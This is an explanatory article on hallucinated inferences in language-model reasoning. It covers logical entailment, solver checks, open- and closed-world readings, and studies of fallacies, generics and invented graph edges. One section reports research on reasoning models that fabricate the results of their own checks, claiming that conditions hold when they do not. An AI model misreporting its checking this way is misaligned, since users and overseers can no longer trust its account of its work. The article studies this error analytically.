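# Hallucinated inferences in language-model logical reasoning and the formal checks that expose them

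## Premises, conclusions and the three verdicts on a claim

A hallucinated inference is a claim that a language model presents as following from a set of premises when those premises disprove it or leave it undecided. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it answers a question by producing text piece by piece. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps that many models write before the answer.

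That procedure does not test whether one sentence follows from another. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, attribute the logical errors in models' reasoning partly to this gap. Many researchers therefore add an outside check, usually a solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. Reading a solver's answers requires a few definitions from logic, which one small example can introduce.

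### Five premises about an office

Premises are the statements a reasoner takes as given, whether or not they are true. Suppose a model receives the five premises below. The right-hand column shows each one in first-order logic, a formal language in which ∀x means "for every x", → means "if ... then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

| Premise | In first-order logic |
|---|---|
| Every auditor is an employee. | ∀x (Auditor(x) → Employee(x)) |
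| No employee is a contractor. | ∀x (Employee(x) → ¬Contractor(x)) |
| Everyone on the night list is an employee or a contractor. | ∀x (NightList(x) → (Employee(x) ∨ Contractor(x))) |
| Dana is an auditor. | Auditor(Dana) |
| Eli is on the night list. | NightList(Eli) |

There are many ways this office could be, depending on how many people there are and which of them are auditors, employees, contractors or on the night list. Each complete way of filling in those details is a situation. Logicians call it a "model", but we avoid that word here because it could be confused with "language model". We exclude any situation that makes a premise false, such as one in which Dana is not an employee. A verdict on a claim is a statement about the situations that remain.

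A claim is *entailed* if it is true in every situation in which all the premises are true, and *contradicted* if it is false in every such situation. It is *undetermined* if it is true in some of them and false in others. The premises are *consistent* if at least one situation makes them all true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces this definition of entailment to the logician Alfred Tarski in 1936. It also restates the idea more simply by calling an argument valid when it has no counterexample, meaning no situation with true premises and a false conclusion.

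Dana is an auditor, every auditor is an employee, and no employee is a contractor. These premises entail the claim "Dana is not a contractor", because she cannot be a contractor in any situation where they are all true. They therefore contradict its denial, "Dana is a contractor".

"Eli is an employee" is different. Eli is on the night list, so he is an employee or a contractor, and because nobody is both, he is exactly one of the two. But the premises do not settle which. Two situations prove it:

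- Dana and Eli are the only people in the office. Dana is an auditor and an employee. Eli is a contractor.
- The same two people, with Dana as before, but Eli is an employee who is not an auditor.

Both offices fit all five premises. "Eli is an employee" is false in the office where he is a contractor and true in the other, so it is undetermined. "Every employee is an auditor" is also undetermined, although it uses the same words as the first premise in a different order. It is true where Eli is a contractor, because Dana is then the only employee and she is an auditor. It is false where Eli is an employee, because he is not an auditor.

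An undetermined claim can still be likely. If 39 of the 40 people on the night list were employees, most people would guess that Eli is one, and they would usually be right. Philosophers call this inductive support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that every swan observed so far was white, but the next may be black. The three verdicts don't measure likelihood. A model that answers "Eli is probably an employee" may be making a sensible guess, but it makes an error if it concludes "therefore Eli is an employee."

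The second premise is needed because formal logic does not use the meanings of words like "employee" and "contractor". It may look too obvious to state, since many readers would assume from the words alone that an employee is not a contractor. Without it, "Dana is not a contractor" is undetermined, because the remaining premises allow her to be both. The encyclopedia gives the example of inferring "Peter is Greg's cousin" from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son". Anyone who knows the word "cousin" will accept this inference, but it is not valid by its form alone. A bridging assumption is a statement that would close such a gap if added to the premises. People constantly supply these assumptions without noticing, which causes a good part of the disagreement between human readers and solvers.

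Undetermined claims therefore vary in how closely they relate to the premises. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen et al., 2026), which relabelled a set of contract questions by strict logic, uses the label Neutral both for claims unrelated to the premises and for those the premises nearly support. "Eli owns a bicycle" has nothing to do with the office premises, but "Eli is an employee" would follow from them if we added the assumption "no contractor is on the night list". A model is presumably much more likely to misjudge the claim about Eli's job than the one about his bicycle.

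### Two questions for a solver

Nobody can go through the situations one by one, since an office can have any number of people and the list never ends. A solver gets round this by searching for a single situation of a given kind, or showing that there is none. To classify a claim, a checker puts two questions to it:

1. Can the premises all be true together with the claim?
2. Can the premises all be true together with the claim's negation?

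The solver answers each question with "sat" (satisfiable, meaning such a situation exists) or "unsat" (no such situation exists). For "Dana is a contractor", the first answer is "unsat", because the premises imply that Dana is an employee and therefore not a contractor. The second is "sat", because an office where Dana is an auditor and an employee meets the conditions. For "Eli is an employee", both answers are "sat", as the two situations above show. The appendix to *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes the same two checks and likewise treats a claim as undetermined by the premises when both answers are yes.

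The verdict depends on negating the claim correctly. The negation of "every employee is an auditor" is "some employee is not an auditor", not "no employee is an auditor". The premises contradict the last statement because Dana is both an employee and an auditor. A checker that used it as the negation would get a yes and then a no, and would declare an undetermined claim proved.

Two yes-or-no questions have four possible pairs of answers. If both answers are no, the premises contradict each other, whatever the claim is. This is because the claim is either true or false in any situation that fits the premises, so if such a situation exists, at least one answer must be yes. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation of a checker that Amazon's cloud business offers to companies, lists a label for each of the four outcomes, and others for text that the system could not translate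 or that was too complex to process.

| Premises with the claim | Premises with its negation | Verdict | In the office example | Usual dataset labels | AWS label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can be true | Cannot be true | Entailed | "Dana is not a contractor" | True, Entailment | VALID |
| Cannot be true | Can be true | Contradicted | "Dana is a contractor" | False, Contradiction | INVALID |
| Can be true | Can be true | Undetermined | "Eli is an employee"; "every employee is an auditor" | Unknown, Uncertain, Neutral | SATISFIABLE |
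| Cannot be true | Cannot be true | No verdict: the premises are inconsistent | Any claim, once "Dana is a contractor" joins the premises | Usually none | IMPOSSIBLE |

If the premises are inconsistent, every claim follows from them. Suppose someone adds "Dana is a contractor" to the five premises, so that no situation fits all six. "Eli is an employee" is then true in every situation that fits them, because there are none in which it could be false, and so is "Eli is not an employee". A checker that used only the ordinary method of refutation, testing whether the premises can hold while the claim is false, would therefore certify any claim. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to write problems out for the widely used solver Z3, and they guard against this error by first testing the premises on their own. The claim is classed as entailed, contradictory or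 "possible but not forced" only if the premises are consistent.

Asking only the first question is just as bad, because a yes means only that the claim is compatible with the premises. Both "Dana is not a contractor" and "Eli is an employee" pass that test, so the second question is needed to tell them apart.

When the answer is yes, the solver can also return the situation it found. For an undetermined claim, the AWS checker gives the user one scenario in which the claim is true and another in which it is false, so the user can compare them to see which fact is missing. For Eli, the two scenarios would differ in his contract.

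The solver Z3 returns "unknown" when it fails to reach an answer, whereas the dataset label Unknown is a definite finding that the premises allow the claim to be either true or false. To keep the two separate, Ganguly and colleagues record timeouts, crashes and "unknown" results as unresolved, with no verdict on the claim. Every verdict applies to the formulas the solver received, so after a bad translation from English, a verdict can be correct for those formulas but wrong for the original claim.

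When the premises are consistent, the verdict on a claim determines the verdict on its negation. If the premises entail the claim, they contradict its negation, and vice versa; if they leave the claim undetermined, they also leave its negation undetermined. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, treat this as a rule that a model's answers should follow, so that negating a claim swaps True and False but leaves Unknown unchanged. Asking the model about both the claim and its negation and comparing the answers can therefore catch some errors without a solver.

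### What silence means

The discussion so far has used the open-world reading, which treats whatever the premises neither state nor imply as undecided. The closed-world reading treats it as false.

The premises put Eli on the night list and include nothing about whether Dana is on it. The claim "Dana is on the night list" is therefore undetermined on the open-world reading, since she may or may not work nights, and false on the closed-world reading. Either reading can be right, depending on the context. People read a staff rota as closed because it is meant to be complete, but they read a witness's recollection of who was in the building as open.

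Applying the closed-world reading to everything at once can make consistent premises inconsistent. In the office example, the five premises imply neither that Eli is an employee nor that he is a contractor, so on the closed-world reading he is neither. But by the third premise he must be one or the other. Dataset builders avoid the problem by allowing only rules without an "or" in the conclusion. Another solution is to close only part of the record. If the night list is declared complete and the rest is left open, "Dana is on the night list" is false, while "Eli is an employee" stays undetermined.

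Tests of language models use both the closed-world and open-world readings. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes versions for each, made up of short English puzzles with facts and rules. In the closed-world version, every answer is True or False. If nothing proves that Charlie is quiet, then "Charlie is quiet" is False and "Charlie is not quiet" is True. In the open-world version, both would be Unknown. So answering False to an unprovable claim can be correct in the closed-world version but a hallucinated inference in the open-world version, on much the same text.

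In *ClosureBench*, Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi (2026) tested how well models follow the reading they are given. In one of their cases, a service may be deployed if it has passed its unit tests and has approval. Service F has passed its tests, but the record does not mention approval. The claim that Service F may be deployed is therefore "unknown" if the record is open and "false" if it is closed. They wrote 320 such scenarios and posed each under three instructions: everything open, everything closed, and only certain listed predicates closed. (A predicate is a property or relation, such as having approval.) The prompt always states which reading applies.

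A stricter measure covers the 192 scenarios in which the right answer depends on the reading, and a model scores on a scenario only if it gets all three versions right. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 93.6% of all questions correctly but scored 77.4% on the stricter measure. Llama 4 Scout fell from 71.2% to 18.2%, while Llama 4 Maverick got 99.3%, so unclear questions are unlikely to explain the low scores. The stricter measure is clearly the better one to use, because one of the study's fixed baselines scored 90% overall but zero on it.

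The most common mistake was excess caution. Mistral Medium 3.5 never treated a predicate as complete when it should have stayed open, but it failed to give the required "false" in over 40% of the cases where the prompt declared the relevant predicate complete, often answering "unknown" instead. Llama 4 Scout erred in both directions and answered barely half of the cases that should have stayed open correctly. Of these mistakes, only definite answers to questions the record leaves open are hallucinated inferences. A study that does not state how it treats missing facts cannot distinguish the two kinds of mistake.

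### What counts as a hallucinated inference

A claim is a hallucinated inference if the model presents it as following from the premises but the premises do not entail it. "So Dana is a contractor", "so Eli is an employee" and "so every employee is an auditor" all qualify. "Let us suppose Eli is an employee" does not, because it is an assumption, not a conclusion.

The opposite error does not count as a hallucinated inference either. A model that answers "unknown" to "Dana is not a contractor" has missed something that follows from the premises, but it has not asserted anything that doesn't. Huang and colleagues point out that an answer of Unknown can mean either that the premises leave the matter open or that the model is unsure and is abstaining. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 204 problems with a strict prompt that left no room for written reasoning, it answered Unknown to 72.6% of the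 claims whose correct label was True or False. They do not take this as a measure of the model's best performance, but it does show that a model can keep its rate of hallucinated inferences low by often answering "unknown", since that answer never counts as one.

Here, a "hallucinated" inference is one whose conclusion does not follow from the premises, whereas the word usually suggests a false statement about the world. Suppose that Eli is in fact an employee, with a payslip to prove it. A model that concludes this from the five premises has still hallucinated the inference, even though the conclusion is true. A valid inference can also lead to a false conclusion. If the file on Dana is wrong and she is really a contractor, a model that concludes from the premises that she is not a contractor has still reasoned correctly.

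*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which get the facts wrong, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the material supplied with it. For example, if an article reports that the US regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and a model's summary says the regulator rejected it, the summary is unfaithful to the article. Hallucinated inferences are faithfulness hallucinations in which the model also claims that a conclusion follows.

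*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single concept to replace the older categories. It defines a hallucination as any inaccurate modelling of a world that shows in the output, and it requires whoever runs an evaluation to specify that world, such as a knowledge base or a source document. This seems a good discipline even for people who keep the older categories. For the office premises, the reference world is the whole range of situations that fit them, and a model goes wrong by treating one of those situations as the only one.

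A right answer is harder to classify when its trace contains a bad step. A trace might read, "Every auditor is an employee, so every employee is an auditor. Dana is an auditor, so she is an employee. Hence she is not a contractor." The conclusion is entailed, but the first step contains a hallucinated inference, which the rest of the argument never uses. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, uses the term "procedural hallucination" for responses whose statements are all correct but were reached by flawed reasoning, and counts them as hallucinations because their correctness is a coincidence. Applying the definition to each claim separately is cleaner. Dana's not being a contractor then passes, even though the intermediate claim that every employee is an auditor fails.

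Even specialists can mistake an undetermined step for a contradicted one. Feng and colleagues discuss a trace about Charlie, born in 2005, who qualifies for a benefit in 2023 if he is under 21 and lives with a parent. A step that wrongly concluded he was "at most 15" would still lead to the right answer. They write that their checker would report this step as inconsistent, because it contradicts the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. But that premise only caps Charlie's age at 18. If he were ten, both the premise and the faulty step would be true, so the step is undetermined on the premises as written. It would be contradicted if a further premise set a high enough minimum age for someone born in 2005.

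Estimates of how often correct answers come with bad steps depend heavily on what counts as a bad step. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that judges each step of a trace against the context the model received, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. Sometimes the model had drawn on outside knowledge that happened to agree with the expected answer, and sometimes it had made an error and then corrected it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces that have a correct answer but an error somewhere in the reasoning. In eight, the error was on an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven, it concerned a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that did not affect the conclusion. The argument for the answer failed in only two. The proportions are rough with so few traces, but the two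 results are compatible because *GRACE* counts a self-corrected error as an unfaithful step even though it leaves the final argument intact.

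## Error analyses: fallacies and invented premises

A few kinds of hallucinated inference are common, and the five office premises illustrate nearly all of them. For each one, the table gives a situation that refutes it. The fourth row also needs the premise "auditors work late".

| Kind of error | What a model might write | A situation that refutes it | Solver's verdict on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
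| Asserting what the premises exclude | "Dana is a contractor." | Any situation that fits the premises | Contradicted |
| Reversing a conditional | "Every auditor is an employee, so every employee is an auditor." | Eli is an employee but not an auditor | Undetermined |
| Dropping an alternative from an "or" | "Eli is on the night list, so he is an employee." | Eli is a contractor | Undetermined |
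| Reading a general statement as a universal rule | "Auditors work late, so Dana works late." | Dana is an exception and leaves at five | Undetermined, if the formalization allows exceptions |
| Inventing a fact | "Eli is an auditor, so he is an employee." | Eli is a contractor | Undetermined |
| Inventing a rule | "No contractor is on the night list, so Eli is an employee." | Eli is a contractor | Undetermined |

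A checker that looked only for contradictions would catch the first row and pass the other five.

The check can miss the errors in the last three rows if the solver is given the invented premises. With the invented rule among its premises, the solver reports "Eli is an employee" as entailed. The checker therefore has to take its premises from the source text, not from the model's account of it. The fourth row can fail in the same way. First-order logic has no symbol for "typically", and a translator who writes "auditors work late" as ∀x (Auditor(x) → WorksLate(x)) repeats the model's mistake, so the solver will derive that Dana works late.

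An invented rule can have the same wording as a bridging assumption, but the model presents the rule as given instead of stating it as an assumption. Contract drafters leave a great deal unstated, and people disagree about which assumptions a reader may supply. The table also omits the causes of these errors. A model may make any of them because the conclusion fits what it learned about the world in training, and separate experiments isolate that influence.

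In practice, too, undetermined claims seem to be a bigger problem than contradicted ones. *Semiotic logical hexagon theory for LLM logical reasoning* (2026) sorts all the mistakes that an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2 made on five benchmarks. In 64.4% of them, the agent answered Unknown when the claim was True or False. In another 24.5%, it answered True or False when the claim was undetermined, and in 11.2% it swapped True and False. The last two groups are hallucinated inferences. They make up a little over a third of the mistakes, and the undetermined claims outnumber the contradicted ones by about two to one. These figures are shares of the mistakes and do not show how often the agent erred.

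Missed conclusions and hallucinated ones do not necessarily increase or decrease together. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) counts them separately in models trained on deduction problems and then tested on problems composed differently. Letting the model read the whole problem in both directions, instead of only left to right, reduced total errors but did not fix the tendency to hallucinate. A heuristic called r2 balanced the two kinds of error.

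### Fallacies that people commit too

Dropping an alternative is a well-known human error, and the erotetic theory of reasoning, set out in a 2022 book by the philosopher Philipp Koralus, predicts when people will make it. The theory holds that people treat an "or" as a question with several candidate answers ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). When new information arrives, they keep the candidate that matches it best and drop the rest. This saves effort but sometimes discards a candidate that is still possible. Asking further questions brings the lost candidates back, and Koralus proved that a reasoner who asks enough questions reaches the standard logical answer.

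Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, used the theory to ask whether language models make the same mistakes as people. They illustrate it with a card problem:

- One of two things is true: Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

About 60% of people say it follows that Mary has an ace. The king in the second premise matches the king in the first alternative, so they focus on the ace-and-king alternative and overlook the queen-and-jack one. But both premises can be true without Mary having an ace. Suppose John has a queen, Mary has a jack and no ace, and Sally has a king. The second alternative is true, which makes the first premise true, and Sally's king makes the second premise true. Mary could equally well have an ace with both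 premises still true, so the claim is undetermined.

The mostly Oxford-based group generated problems of this type with a program that took stock examples from Koralus's book and altered them at random, for instance by negating a statement or adding an alternative. The program then combined the results until the theory predicted a single definite conclusion that did not follow. The group discarded 17 of the 400 resulting problems because they did not meet the conditions. For the remaining 383, it used twelve mostly fanciful themes, such as alchemy and newly discovered planets, so that a model could not rely on memorized puzzles or everyday knowledge. In each prompt, the group asked what, if anything, followed, and warned that possibly nothing did.

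Thirty-eight models answered in plain English. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, translated each answer into a formula without seeing the premises, and a solver marked the answer wrong if the premises did not entail it. Every wrong answer in the study is therefore a hallucinated inference in the sense used here, although the test does not distinguish conclusions that contradict the premises from those that the premises neither prove nor disprove.

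The models were right 40.6% of the time on average, with a range from 18.6% to 91.7%. These results are worse than they look, because a model could have scored 100% by answering "nothing follows" to every question. The scoring counts that reply as correct, since an empty conclusion cannot be false.

Richardson and colleagues' main result is that models rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models, tended to have a larger share of wrong answers that matched the predicted human fallacy. The rank correlation was 0.360, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two rankings agree perfectly. It was 0.489 when they ranked 19 of the models by estimated training compute instead. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation between models unexplained. Correctness did not rise with the rating (a correlation of −0.04), and predicted fallacies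 did not rise significantly as a proportion of all answers.

In one simple case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given the premises that moon 2 either is or is not visible to the naked eye, and that either asteroid B or moon 2 is visible. It concluded that moon 2 is visible. This does not follow, because asteroid B may be the visible one. The first premise would be true of any moon, so it adds nothing except another mention of moon 2.

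In a longer answer, the small model Phi-3 mini went wrong by ignoring one of the two alternatives in a premise. The premise was that voidite (an imaginary material) is electrically insulating, or else it is not self-repairing and darkonium is not radioactive. Another premise made voidite self-repairing, which rules out the second alternative, so voidite must be insulating. The model instead treated the second alternative as true, noted that this contradicted voidite being self-repairing, and dealt with the contradiction by declaring the premise false. It then concluded that darkonium is not radioactive, which the premises leave open. Richardson and colleagues trace the error to an earlier step, where the model identified voidite with the unnamed self-repairing thing in a further premise. That step looks harmless, because the premises already state that voidite is self-repairing. The error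 starts later, when the model ignored the alternative that voidite is insulating.

The order of the premises doesn't change what follows from them, but it does affect how people reason, and the theory predicts that reversing it will often block the fallacy. Reversing the order turned between 20% and 88% of each model's fallacies into correct answers, and the change was statistically significant for 27 of the 38 models. The figure was 68% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These corrections may not be due to order alone, because Richardson and colleagues report no control in which they asked again in the original order, and a model that answers with some randomness will correct some of its mistakes on a second try. The theme also changes along with the order in the one pair of prompts they print. Still, the drop in fallacies is large for many models and in the direction the theory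 predicts.

The study has other limits. The program kept only problems where it expected a fallacy, so the 40.6% doesn't measure how often models err on ordinary questions. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. Reasoning models, which learn to write a long reasoning trace before answering, could use only 2,400 tokens (word fragments) for that trace, and the printed prompts instructed every model to answer immediately.

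That last point may matter a lot. The test statistic reported for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, matches a drop from two predicted fallacies to one when the premises were reversed. The same arithmetic gives roughly 90 predicted fallacies for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before the reversal. If this is right, o1-mini largely avoided these particular fallacies even on a short budget, and the overall trend provides little evidence about reasoning models.

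People also make the other errors in the table, even when writing careful solutions for others to learn from. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examines 39 steps in human-written derivations that a solver had found not to follow from the premises. In 21 of them, the human had reasoned badly by leaving out a required condition, inventing a premise from information that was not available, or building on an earlier bad step. The other 18 came from faults in the translation into logic or in the dataset's own formulas.

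### "Birds fly" and "all birds fly"

Linguists call a sentence like "birds fly" a generic. It states a general truth that allows exceptions, so penguins do not refute it. A reader can reasonably infer from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, if they are ready to drop that conclusion when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Such an inference is called defeasible, and it is not an entailment.

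Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether 28 models distinguish defeasible from deductive inference. In one set of questions, the premises were of the form "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat". The models had to say whether one could defeasibly infer that Chuck is cute (yes), and whether it follows deductively (no). A third version changed the first premise to "all cats are cute", so that the conclusion does follow deductively (yes). Average scores on the three versions were 80.5%, 25.1% and 74.8%. In the second version, the models accepted a conclusion that the premises only make reasonable as a strict deduction about three times in four.

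The most obvious explanation is that the models took "cats are cute" to mean "all cats are cute", but Kirkpatrick and Sterken acknowledge that some models may have tended to answer "yes" whatever the question. A model that always answered "yes" would score 100%, 0% and 100%, which is fairly close to the real figures. The models may also have ignored the difference between "defeasibly infer" and "deductively follow".

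There is some evidence that the models were not simply answering "yes" to every question. When the premises added that Tweety does not fly, the models correctly answered "no" about nine times in ten when asked whether Tweety flies. Their written explanations are more direct evidence that they misread generics as universal statements. Given the nonsense premise "Snerfs are happy", GPT-4 explained that it implies that all Snerfs are happy, whatever else may be true of them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken read through wrong answers from three models and found that this misreading was one of four recurring faults. So the misreading is real, but the yes-or-no scores cannot show how common it is.

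Some of the scores also need careful interpretation, because inconsistent premises entail every statement. If all birds fly, Tweety is a bird and Tweety does not fly, the premises entail even "Tweety flies", so the answer key expects "yes". The models gave that answer only 7% of the time, but it is hard to count this as a fault.

When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on the defeasible questions fell by an average of 11 percentage points among models that scored above 75% without it. In some explanations, the model treated a single exception as refuting the whole generalization. GPT-4o, however, improved. The newest models in the study date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model, so the study doesn't show whether a model trained to reason at length would do better.

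A solver can sometimes expose this misreading. People find nothing wrong with the premises "birds fly", "penguins don't fly", "all penguins are birds" and "Tweety is a penguin". But if a translator turns both generics into universal rules, Tweety must both fly and not fly, and the solver reports that the premises are inconsistent. With only "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", the same misreading produces no inconsistency for the solver to report.

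### Invented edges in graph colouring

The errors so far start from premises given in the problem, but researchers have also found models using invented premises in graph colouring. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). The task is to colour the vertices with a fixed number of colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour, or to say that this is impossible.

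One invented edge can make a solvable graph-colouring problem unsolvable. Suppose Alice is friends with Bob, Bob with Carol, Carol with Dave, and Dave with Alice. Each must wear a red or a blue shirt, and no two friends may match. Alice and Carol can wear red, and Bob and Dave blue. If a model wrongly adds a friendship between Alice and Carol, then Alice, Bob and Carol are all friends with one another and need three colours. The model then reports that the task is impossible, though its reasoning from the altered list may be flawless.

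Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) found this pattern in larger puzzles in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*. They tested six reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 3 Mini Beta, DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. The main set had 500 graphs with eight vertices and four colours. Every prompt listed all the edges, either as pairs of numbers or as friendships between people choosing shirts. Because the list is meant to be complete, the closed-world reading applies, and a model that asserts an unlisted edge contradicts the prompt.

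Almost every model's most common error was to call a colourable graph uncolourable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on more than 10% of the colourable graphs in the number version and more than 20% in the friendship version, while o3-mini at its highest effort setting made two errors in 5,000 attempts across both versions.

Heyman and Zylberberg then searched the models' traces and explanations for edges that were not in the graph. For each false "impossible", they checked whether adding the invented edges would make the graph uncolourable. If so, the invention probably caused the error. This was the case for 33 of 39 such errors by DeepSeek-R1 in the number version and 15 of 16 by Gemini 2.5 Pro in the friendship version, but only 17 of 143 by Grok 3 Mini at low effort in the number version. These counts are probably underestimates, because the search method misses some inventions. For o1-mini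 and the lower settings of o3-mini, there was too little text to search.

Models most often invented an edge between the last two vertices, 6 and 7, or between George and Heather, the last two people on the list. This pattern let Heyman and Zylberberg test for invented edges without relying on traces, which may not reflect how a model reached its answer. They built 400 colourable graphs that lacked the edge between 6 and 7 and would become uncolourable if it were added. Almost every model made more errors on these than on other colourable graphs with the same number of edges. In the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini at low effort, the share of errors that invented edges could explain also rose sharply, which suggests that the graphs were not just harder for some unrelated reason.

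The same two authors had earlier attributed these failures to poor search: the models were bad at backtracking from a wrong choice. They now withdraw that explanation. Among graphs with the same number of edges, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer errors on the ones that should require more backtracking.

High effort settings reduced errors but did not eliminate them. On graphs with twelve vertices and six colours, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini at high effort erred in at most a few percent of attempts. Most of their false "impossible" answers again contained invented edges that would have made the answers correct if the edges had been real, except for Grok 3 Mini in the number version (9 of 24). The most frequently invented edge was again the one between the last two vertices. Many other responses contained an invented edge that did not make the answer wrong, because the graph was uncolourable anyway,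 the extra edge left it colourable, or the model noticed its mistake in time. These results concern one type of puzzle, and the analysis did not cover edges that a model had forgotten.

### Fabricated checks on harder problems

A model can also invent the results of its own checking. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATQuest*, set models the kind of problem that solvers handle, with conditions such as these four:

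- x₁ or not x₂ or x₃
- not x₁ or x₂ or x₃
- x₁ or x₂
- not x₃

The only solution makes x₁ and x₂ true and x₃ false. If a model sets only x₁ to true and then writes that all four conditions hold, it has fabricated a check, because the second condition fails.

Zhao and colleagues audited the wrong answers that o3-mini, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 gave to 80 problems of four types. The simplest type required a solution. The others required an assignment that satisfies as many conditions as possible, a minimal set of conditions to remove so that the rest can all hold, or a minimal set of conditions that cannot all hold together. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the errors, distinguishing ordinary mistakes and repetitive loops from fabricated checks and invented shortcuts (rules of logic that do not exist). Under the categories in the table of errors, fabricated checks count as invented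 facts, and invented shortcuts as invented rules.

The next table shows how often a response contained a fabricated check or an invented shortcut. Zhao and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of decisions a conventional solver needed.

| Model | Easy problems (3–10 decisions) | Medium problems (10–76) | Hard problems (76–903) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 10.3% | 60.0% | 69.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.7% | 64.0% | 100.0% |
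| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.5% | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The table does not quite establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that easy problems produce ordinary slips while hard ones lead models to fabricate. Its percentages are shares of all responses, and harder problems produce more wrong answers of every kind, so the percentages would rise even if the mix of errors stayed the same. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 also fabricated in more than half of their responses to the easiest problems.

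The breakdown by type of problem is better evidence. When QwQ-32B only had to find a solution, 35% of its responses contained slips and 60% contained fabrications. When it had to find a minimal set of conditions to remove, none of its responses contained slips and all contained fabrications. Between the same two tasks, o3-mini's slip rate stayed at 5% while its fabrication rate rose from 10% to 75%. But when o3-mini had to satisfy as many conditions as possible, both rates were 45%. So the mix seems to shift towards fabrication on harder tasks, with exceptions.

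The labels may be unreliable. A false claim that a condition holds counts as a fabricated check, but a model could easily make one by losing track of a variable, which is supposed to count as a slip. A human expert reviewed 10% of the labels, but the paper gives no rate of agreement. Each difficulty band has only 25 to 29 problems, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

Zhao and colleagues also print extracts from traces on problems in a compact machine format that leaves out the word "or". In one, DeepSeek-R1 read a condition meaning "not x₅ or not x₁" and inferred that both variables must be false, although only one has to be. QwQ-32B made the same kind of mistake but noticed it a moment later. The mistake resembles the dropped alternative, since the model treats an open choice as settled.

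### Evidence from 2026

None of the four main studies above includes a model released in 2026. The error analyses published that year cover only some newer models, and mostly on different tasks.

The clearest overlap between fallacies and invented premises is in Sun and Saparov (2025), *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, whose current version tests seven models, including GPT-5.4. The models must propose hypotheses that explain observations in an imaginary world. In one problem, Jerry and Pamela are dalpists, and so is Amy, because she is a porpor and all porpors are dalpists. All three are also rompuses. The best explanation is that dalpists are rompuses. A model answered that rompuses are dalpists, which reverses the rule and doesn't explain why the three are rompuses. In another problem, the right answer was that Mary is a yimple, but a model answered that she is a "dolphant",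 a word that doesn't appear in the problem. Inventions like this usually came from worked examples earlier in the prompt.

Reversed rules and invented entities thus still appear in a recent set of models, but the study is limited evidence. Sun and Saparov break down the errors by problem difficulty, not by model, so it is unclear how many came from GPT-5.4, which did much better overall than the older Llama 3 70B. The most common error at every level of difficulty was instead adding unnecessary hypotheses. A hypothesis is not supposed to be entailed, and even the correct answer, "dalpists are rompuses", is undetermined by what the model was told. A hypothesis would become a hallucinated inference only if the model claimed that it followed from that information.

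*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a program that checks each formal proof and stops at the first error. That error is often syntactic in weaker models and tends to be logical in stronger ones, although the strongest models fail too rarely for detailed statistics. This loosely fits the Oxford result, since faulty inferences make up a larger share of the remaining errors as cruder mistakes disappear.

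Models do not reliably correct such steps in long reasoning traces either. *ARBOR* (2026) examines the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from 2025, for deductions that the state of the problem does not support. On every task, the model's own checking caught fewer than a third of the unsupported deductions of one major type. Deductions of this type were on the path to most of the wrong answers but few of the right ones. When checking its work, the model also rejected lines of reasoning that would have worked, and it rarely returned to them. These rejections mostly wasted time, whereas the unsupported deductions led to wrong answers.

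Nobody seems to have rerun the premise-order test, the graph-colouring puzzles or the questions about generics on 2026 models. The large gap between low and high effort in the graph-colouring study suggests that current models would make fewer of these errors on puzzles of the same size. It is unclear whether they would still invent an edge between the last two vertices of a much larger graph. This would be easy to test, since a program can generate the graphs and check every edge that a model mentions.

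## Theoretical accounts of why models assert what does not follow

Error analyses can show which mistakes models make, but rarely why. Theorists have attributed hallucinations to associations learned from training text, tests that reward guessing, and limits on what any program can compute. Most of this work is about false statements of fact, so it is unclear how much of each argument still applies when the prompt contains all the premises.

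### When a familiar association outweighs the deciding condition

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a frequent association can override the condition that decides a question. It introduces the model with the example of someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many language models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to get there too.

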